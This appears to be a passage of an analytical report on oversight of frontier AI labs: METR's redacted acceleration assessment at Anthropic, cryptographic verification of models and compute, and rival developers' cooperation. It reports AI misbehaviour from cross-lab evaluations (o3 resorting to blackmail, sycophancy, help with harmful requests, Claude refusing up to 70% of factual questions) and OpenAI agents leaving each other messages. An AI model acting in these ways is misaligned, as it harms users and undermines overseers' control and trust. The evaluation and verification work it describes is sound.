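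METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without it.

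Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

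The figures of 12 and 2 could both be correct. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and half on waiting for experiments that AI doesn't speed up. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. The even split is invented, and the example doesn't show that employees estimated their own productivity correctly.

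METR saw no evidence of a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, since its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### What readers could check after the redactions

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

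| METR's finding | What readers can see | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores rose 1.9 times as fast | A trend that includes unreleased models, with its margin of error | The scores of models that they can't test |
| Growth in training compute was not the cause | METR's statement that it is confident | The internal compute figures METR relied on |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | Summaries of polls and interviews | How METR weighed these against the private evidence |
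| No major bottleneck was visible for the next year | METR's view and its doubts about it | The analysis of the bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

Outsiders can't reproduce even the best-supported finding. Zvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is much clearer with the unreleased models included, three of which finished training between July and October. The system card for a smaller released model, Haiku 5.5, had reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it used this newer data.

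METR's comments on the redactions appear in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which republishes the report. METR wrote that the report was not transparent about the evidence, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important. It included a table of important pieces of evidence, marking which ones it could discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

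Zvi infers that METR had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. I'm less sure, because METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports disagreements within METR's team. The redacted evidence might persuade a sceptical reader or give them new reasons for doubt.

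There is still some reason to trust METR's judgement here. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though both relied on the same company's data.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them by arguing that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The argument is plausible, because explaining which research methods had become twice as productive would be close to giving instructions. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and would have had a commercial reason to hide the same pages even if they posed no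 danger. An outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material each reason covers.

The roadmap argument is also much stronger against publishing the evidence than against showing it to a few more people. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants members of Congress to see the full report. A congressional committee might leak it, but a second group of experts under strict confidentiality could at least say whether they interpret the evidence as METR does.

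The missing evidence is also relevant to Anthropic's own obligations. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and Anthropic's safety framework, and thought the company had already crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the framework. If that analysis disagrees with Cotra's, the public will have little way to judge between them.

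METR published a second report at the same time, reviewing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. The redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, but the finding is still valuable because people who read only the public version would have underestimated the pace of research and had no way to discover their mistake.

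The embedded programme's rules should make redactions on this scale harder. Staff numbers, training efficiency and bottleneck analysis don't obviously count as customer data, privileged material or model architecture. If Anthropic removed similar evidence from one of the embedded team's reports, METR could publicly dispute the decision. Such a case would be a good test of whether the categories are as narrow as Anthropic says, since a company could stretch "architecture" to cover much of what it knows about training.

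### Can six people examine a whole company?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes METR's access but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of established practice. METR's staff would have to read risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results while designing their own evaluations, and Krell expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up. He would judge the programme by whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

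The November assessment supports his point about workload. METR needed about 11 weeks to investigate one broad question, even with help from two well-informed Anthropic researchers. At that pace, a team could complete four or five such investigations a year, while Anthropic's models and safeguards kept changing.

But six people don't have to read everything to find a common problem. Suppose Anthropic had mishandled 5% of a large number of safety alerts, and METR examined 60 of them at random. The chance of finding at least one mishandled alert would be

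1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

If only one alert in 1,000 had gone wrong, the chance would be about 6%. These numbers are illustrative and assume that METR has the complete list of alerts and picks the sample itself. A small team can therefore detect habitual carelessness quite well, but it would probably miss a single concealed training run unless somebody told it where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, which is the best available help with rare problems.

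Apollo also has six people at OpenAI, but they have four months to test four claims about one danger. They may well examine that danger more thoroughly than METR's six can at Anthropic. But if they find a different problem, they will need OpenAI's agreement to pursue it.

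## Verifying claims without revealing secrets

Anthropic cut most of the strongest evidence from METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research, arguing that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Many safety claims are similarly hard to prove without revealing information that rivals or attackers could use. A company could prove that it catches misbehaving AI agents by publishing exactly what its monitoring looks for, but attackers would then know what to avoid. It could prove how much computing power went into a training run by handing over the records, but a rival could use them to copy the training.

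### Why arms inspections are rare

Governments have faced a similar problem with weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections under an agreement must reveal enough to make cheating risky, without revealing so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that offers it better terms for not doing so. Without inspections, an agreement can hold only if

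δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is what the two states save by keeping the agreement, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that spies notice an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. G is how much more a cheating state gains from getting new weapons than from being caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is how much the states value the next period relative to this one. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

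For illustration, suppose S = 10, G = 60, λ = 0.1, k = 1, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 5, so spies need at least a 44% chance of noticing. If they have only a 20% chance, the agreement fails unless inspectors make up the difference. Those inspectors may also learn how to attack the bases they visit.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the time covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq wasn't hiding weapons programmes,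 but other countries couldn't be sure of that.

As the Iraqi case shows, a developer's refusal to open its records isn't proof of guilt, but outsiders still can't rely on a claim they can't check. A computer can check an AI developer's digital records without showing them to the inspector, an option those governments mostly lacked.

### The five parts of structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency" to mean arrangements that enforce rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents. The paper divides the problem into five parts and illustrates each with the example of a mailed letter.

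| Part | In a letter | In an outside test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | An envelope stops the postal service from reading it | The evaluator can't see the weights, and the developer can't see the questions |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out sensitive details | Nobody can reconstruct the weights or questions from the published score |
| Input verification | A signature shows who wrote it | Both sides can confirm that the test used the right model and questions |
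| Output verification | A wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it | Both sides can confirm that the agreed test produced the score |
| Flow governance | It travels in a safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side can change the test or release more results alone |

The framework also explains why simpler arrangements fail. An evaluator who receives a copy of the weights can keep it or have it stolen. A training log that shows how much computing power a company used usually reveals other information too, just as a driver's licence shown to prove someone's age also reveals their address. The company could let a trusted auditor read everything, but someone would then have to oversee the auditor.

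Protecting privacy can also make verification harder. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) points out that hiding inputs and limiting outputs can leave recipients unable to judge whether the information is accurate. Redaction has this drawback because it removes the evidence along with the secret. The three methods below try to keep some of the evidence.

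### Committing to a training record

A developer could keep a record of a training run as it happens, including the data, the code and regular checkpoints. It could commit to the record by running each entry through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The same file always has the same fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with that fingerprint.

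The developer then combines the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. The developer publishes the final fingerprint with a date. Months later, an auditor picks some entries at random. The developer hands them over, together with the few other fingerprints the auditor needs to recalculate the published one (about 20 per entry for a record with a million entries). If the developer has altered any of these entries since publishing the fingerprint, the recalculated one won't match it.

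The developer should also add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise the auditor could uncover a short entry it wasn't supposed to see, such as the number of chips, by hashing every plausible number until one matched.

The public learns only that some record existed by the date of publication. The auditor learns what is in the entries it opens, and the developer learns which entries the auditor picked. If the developer forged one of 10,000 entries, an auditor that opened 100 would have only a 1% chance of picking the forged one.

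A commitment stops a developer from rewriting its record after an accident, but it doesn't show that the original record was true. An auditor could repeat a short stretch of training to check whether one checkpoint leads to the next, though small rounding differences can prevent an exact match. The record wouldn't reveal a separate training run that the developer left out.

### Running a private test on a private model

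A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read what is inside. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. It worked roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator each prepare a fake version of their material in the same format as the real one, so that a researcher can write the test without seeing any secrets.
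2. Both sides read the test code and agree on what it may release and to whom.
3. The chip signs a measurement of the software loaded on it, using a key held in the hardware. Both sides can check the signature to make sure that only the approved software will run. This is called attestation.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights into the enclave, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
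5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The evaluator learns the results but not the weights. The developer learns what the test code does but not the questions, and sees the results only if both sides agreed. The 2024 pilot revealed the model's architecture, which a developer with a secret design might not accept.

Both sides still have to trust the hardware and whoever checks its signatures. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting held that May, warns that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* adds that Nvidia's declared protection for the H100, the chip used in the pilot, doesn't cover such attacks.

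Hiding the questions also has drawbacks. The developer can't spot mistakes in the evaluator's answer key, and if the model fails, the developer can't easily fix the cause until the evaluator shares some details.

### Proving which model produced a reply

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement would be that the weights with a given fingerprint produce a given reply to a given prompt.

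A model's calculation is a very long series of additions and multiplications. The provider could prove that it did them correctly by publishing every step, but this would give away the weights. Instead, it commits to the steps, and the checker tests them all at once with a random number. Suppose there are three steps with errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, which should all be zero. The checker picks a random r and tests whether

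e₁ + r·e₂ + r²·e₃ = 0.

If any error isn't zero, at most two values of r will pass. When r comes from an enormous set, a cheat has almost no chance of passing. Real systems extend this idea to billions of steps and add random values that hide the weights.

The customer already has the prompt and the reply, and learns only that the committed weights produced the reply. The provider learns nothing new about the customer. Unlike an enclave test, this method doesn't require anyone to trust a chip manufacturer.

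### Working demonstrations of private testing

The 2024 pilot used GPT-2, a public model, and five rows of test data. Anthropic and the institute took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on and run the test, but computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Most of the delay came from people reviewing and approving what would run, so faster chips wouldn't have helped much.

In June 2025, *Attestable Audits* described a prototype that ran common audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1 inside secure hardware. The design also includes a public registry of signed results, so users can later check whether the model they are using passed.

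In August 2026, Google DeepMind tested a private Gemini model in a double-blind evaluation. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their questions, so it couldn't train later models on them (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and that Google couldn't see the model's answers either.

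This was an advance on the 2024 pilot because both sides had something to lose. But the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the company being tested probably had physical control of the machines that held the questions. Enclaves are most vulnerable to physical attacks. There is no evidence that Google tried one, but using a neutral party's data centre would make the result more convincing. Flash-Lite is also a small model. The AViD summary says that current enclaves typically aren't practical for running the most powerful models at scale, because those models' weights take up several terabytes of memory.

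### FlashProve: cost and limits

Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", meaning proof of which weights produced a reply. On 2 November 2026 it released one called FlashProve, which uses zero-knowledge proofs. It tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these measurements:

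| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Preparation | About 39 minutes per model, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request, plus a 6.5 MB commitment that the customer downloads |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Extra computing | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

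A proof for 1,024 tokens would therefore take about nine seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. That is more than 5,000 times as long, though the hardware may have differed. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model, but according to noze, nobody outside the company could rerun its benchmarks as of 12 August.

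Few companies would pay 72 times as much to prove every reply. If customers asked for proof of one reply in 1,000, chosen at random, this would add only about 7% to 9% to GPU time. The provider would have to deliver each reply before learning whether it had to prove that reply. Otherwise it could use the right model for the replies it had to prove and a cheaper one for the rest.

FlashProve's restrictions are harder to work around. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than a normal conversation with an AI agent. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and an attacker who timed the proofs might learn something about the weights.

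FlashProve also proves a calculation that providers don't normally run. It uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token, whereas ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic (rounded decimals) and often choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model's top choices. No reply matched at every position, even though nobody had substituted a model. An honest provider would therefore fail a strict check unless it changed how it ran the model. FlashProve has a looser setting that tolerates some differences, but it gives weaker assurance about where the text came from.

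Anthropic's team wrote proofs of FlashProve's security in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The Lean proofs don't cover the fast program customers would use, although that program agreed with a slower, formally verified one on every test proof. Anthropic won't promise that its paper, its formal proofs and its running code all match. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use the system.

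Researchers have demonstrated methods that need less computation but give up something else. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) commit to a record of the model's calculation in a Merkle tree and open only random parts of it. This cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds on two small models, but a checker could miss an error in an unopened part. *Maverick* (2026), a verification system unrelated to Meta's model of that name, adds almost no work for the server, but its developers built it for models whose weights are public. Much of FlashProve's computation may therefore go towards keeping weights secret.

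### Verifying how much compute a developer used, and for what

Nobody has yet demonstrated a full check on how much computing power a frontier developer uses and for what purpose. Anthropic suggested that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). But rules meant to slow development would mainly have to limit training, and FlashProve only covers replies from an existing model.

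The amount of computation is the easier half to verify. Suppose an inspector knows that a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, so the inspector could rule out a run of that size in a week without seeing any code. However, a developer could still spread a run over several sites or use chips that the inspector didn't know about.

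The purpose is harder to establish, because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Researchers at the AViD workshop discussed several partial solutions, all of them still at an early stage:

- Sensors could measure a data centre's power use and distinguish broad types of work. The readings would be coarse, which limits both what they prove and what they leak.
- Zero-knowledge proofs could cover the amount of computation in a training run as well as a model's replies.
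- A developer could securely log what its models receive and produce, and an inspector could rerun a random sample to check for discrepancies.
- A data centre could prove that it had erased or filled its chips' memory, leaving no room for undeclared work.

Power sensors are the closest equivalent to counting warships, because an inspector can measure from outside without trusting the developer's hardware. For the same reason, they are probably the most promising option between hostile countries. They would reveal too little to be of much use in an ordinary audit, where the developer is more cooperative.

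Tinfoil (2026), a company whose enclave software the project used, describes a proposal for deeper private tests. The design, by the think tank Pour Demain, would let auditors record and alter some of what happens inside a model without taking its weights, in effect giving them limited white-box access.

### Worked example: is this the model that was evaluated?

A developer could combine an enclave test with zero-knowledge proofs to show that the model it serves is the one the evaluators tested. During the test, the enclave calculates a fingerprint of the weights and signs it together with the score. The evaluator publishes the fingerprint, and customers can then ask for proofs that their replies came from weights that match it.

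| Part of the claim | What would prove it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators tested the weights behind F | The enclave's signature | Whether anyone tampered with the hardware |
| Customers have the right fingerprint | The evaluator publishes it independently | Whether customers compare it |
| A given reply came from those weights | A zero-knowledge proof | Replies, or parts of replies, that nobody checked |
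| The rest of the service is unchanged | Neither method | Whether the developer removed a filter or gave the model new tools |
| The evaluation could have found the danger | Neither method | Whether the questions covered it and the model tried its best |

Customers shouldn't get F only from the developer, because a dishonest developer could give them the fingerprint of whichever model it was actually serving. The evaluator would also have to test the whole-number version that customers use, because the ordinary version's fingerprint wouldn't match even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

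The last row matters most, because a perfect proof can connect a model to a useless test. The value of the proof also depends on how likely the developer was to swap the model. Suppose a pass from an auditor like the one in the earlier hospital example raises the probability that a model is safe from 0.60 to 0.82, and an untested replacement would be safe with probability 0.60. If the auditor passed only 10% of unsafe models instead of 30%, a pass would raise the probability that the tested model is safe to 0.93.

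| Chance that the developer swapped the model | Probability that the served model is safe | With proof that it wasn't swapped | With the better test instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

A customer who mostly trusts the developer not to swap models would gain far more from a better evaluation than from a cryptographic proof. The proof would be worth more to a customer who buys through an unknown reseller with a reason to substitute a cheaper model.

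## Collaboration between competing developers

Rival developers could use cryptographic proofs to check each other's promises, but most of what they have exchanged so far doesn't require cryptography. In 2025 the largest American developers agreed to warn each other about attacks on their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour. By September 2026 these two companies and Google DeepMind were discussing a common standards body.

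### What rivals can share

Collaboration on safety covers several activities, which benefit different parties and require companies to reveal different things.

| What developers share | Who gains | What the sharer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Every developer that uses it, and the public | Methods that might also make a rival's models more capable |
| Evaluation methods | Developers without good tests of their own | Which dangers it looks for, and questions that a rival could train on |
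| Threat information | Every developer that faces the same attackers | Its own weaknesses |
| Access to its models | The model's developer, which learns what its own tests missed, and the tester, which can improve its methods | How its models behave with fewer safeguards |
| Plans about pace | Developers that would slow down if others did, and the public if the danger is real | How capable its unreleased models are and when it expects to finish the next one |

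Threat information is probably the easiest to share. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models, and warning them about it reveals little else. Plans about the pace of development are the hardest to share, because a company can't agree to pause at some level of capability without revealing how close it is to that level. Such an agreement might also be illegal.

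### Why careful companies might still cut corners

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why companies that would prefer to be careful might still spend too little on safety. Careful development takes time, and the first company to offer a new kind of system may win customers, data and staff that its rivals then find hard to get. If one company cuts its testing to go faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all done so, they are in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems. This is a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

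Drug companies also want to reach the market first. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think these companies most likely avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. These pressures are weaker for AI companies, since customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and many of the people it might harm aren't customers. Their argument also assumes that being first is an advantage, though they concede it may not be, because a company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

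Cooperation here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies can do this and still compete on everything else.

Suppose a company gets a if both it and its rival cooperate, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. If p is the probability that the rival cooperates, the company should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

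With the invented values a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, p must be above 2/3. Askell and colleagues derive five factors from the inequality.

| Factor | In the formula | What could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Higher p | Evidence that the rival does its safety work |
| Shared upside | Higher a | Customers who pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | Higher b | Customers who wait for a careful company that is late |
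| Low advantage | Lower c | Fines and lawsuits against companies that cut corners |
| Shared downside | Lower d | Liability that makes a race to the bottom costly for everyone in it |

In this example, changing any one of the four payoffs by 2 in favour of caution lowers the required probability from 2/3 to 1/2. But if c rose above 10, the company would do better by cutting corners whatever it expected its rival to do, and no amount of trust would help. A close race raises c, because saving a little time may be enough to take the lead.

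The example, a single choice between two options, makes the problem look harder than it is, because companies deal with each other for years and can retaliate against a rival that cheats. It also leaves out that companies may honestly disagree about whether one of them has kept its word, and that a company may neglect safety without meaning to.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, whom its director, Meserole (2026), listed in testimony that June as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that they had all signed an agreement to share information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three subjects:

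- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as a group that is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside the Forum. This would fill a gap, since neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

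These are useful things to share, but it is hard to tell how much sharing them has helped. The update doesn't say how many warnings members sent or give an example of a company fixing a flaw because of one. The agreement itself isn't public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't see whether or how the Forum enforces it. The same commenter suggests that a private channel has an advantage over publication, because a company's lawyers might let it send rivals sensitive safety research that they wouldn't let it publish.

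Events in the summer of 2026 tested the agreement. The messages that OpenAI's agents left for each other in May seem to fit the category of model autonomy. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI told the other members about them. Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach in July, so any earlier private warning had no visible effect.

Frontier Model Forum members may share information more readily when their own business is at risk. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying a Bloomberg report, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using the Forum from April 2026 to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation means training a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities. The post is a weak source, but such cooperation is plausible because each company benefits directly. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026)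 called for clearer protections for companies that share information, which suggests that legal concerns still prevent some sharing.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests. The companies exchanged results to avoid misunderstandings before both published on 27 August.

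*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An AI agent based on Claude played the user in thousands of long conversations with four OpenAI models and two Claude models. Some users asked for help with terrorist attacks, while others had delusions that a careful assistant shouldn't encourage. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested.

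No model was severely misaligned, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help with clearly harmful requests, often with no excuse from the user and sometimes after a flimsy one. Every model except o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In a scenario designed to tempt models into blackmail, o3 resorted to it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

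OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke factual mistakes, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more mistakes. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall.

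Anthropic's most credible finding is that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models, because that result didn't flatter Anthropic. A rival has expertise that many outside assessors lack, and it has no contract with the developer that it could lose by being critical. It has a commercial reason to find fault, but it may also be tempted to be lenient if it knows the developer is about to publish a report on the rival's own models.

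The tests had several limits:

- They covered only models that were already on sale, so they couldn't delay a dangerous release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.
- Anthropic ran many of its tests with software it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because of this.
- Anthropic couldn't use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning.
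- Anthropic had designed the blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, so they may have missed faults peculiar to OpenAI's models.

For these reasons, neither company wanted readers to treat the results as a precise ranking. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities, but some of Anthropic's scenarios covered behaviour that OpenAI's tests did not emphasise. Anthropic learned about faults in both its models and its tests.

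Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing. They take a lot of organising, and the testers must work with unfamiliar models. Anthropic thought that publishing its test materials could help more developers with less effort. Access between competitors can also end abruptly. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a repost of an article from the news site Techzine, Anthropic soon revoked OpenAI's special access after a dispute over its terms of use.

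### The talks of September 2026

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, quotes him as saying that companies in other industries, such as airlines, have often helped each other on safety. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had begun discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called on the industry to "pace the frontier", so the talks weren't simply a response to it.

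According to Asianet Newsable, the talks seem to have concerned safety cooperation, not a general slowdown. Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report, noted that the companies had published no joint text on the scope, length or aims of the talks and had not announced whether they would exchange test results or adopt binding rules.

Later that month, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies wanted to model the new body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

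FINRA is a private organisation that can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The planned body would copy FINRA without this supervision. A comparison by Askell and colleagues suggests that supervision matters. An American nuclear industry body that inspects power plants has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a chemical industry safety programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear body's programme and impose meaningful sanctions. A standards body that answered only to AI companies could still write good tests, but it would struggle to make a founding member delay a valuable release.

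### Does more information make a race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race in which extra information can make a disaster more likely. This is a reason to question the assumption, often made by people who want rivals to trust each other, that rivals should know more about each other.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

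Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower on average.
- It can overtake by choosing a level of safety just below s − D, which is worth almost s − D.

The follower therefore overtakes only if s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses

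s = min(1, D/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of D = 0.2, raising enmity from e = 0.5 to e = 1 lowers the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. With that lead, the leader takes full precautions only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

To compare different amounts of information, the paper supposes that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

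| Enmity e | μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in the model, because a team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals can't discover that the race is close and take extra risks to win. But the first column assumes that teams don't know their own capability either. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test their own models constantly, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns.

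Sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer when enmity is moderate and skipping precautions brings a large advantage, but more dangerous when skill matters more. This only weakly supports either secrecy or the assumption that publishing figures such as OpenAI's on perplexity will make a race safer.

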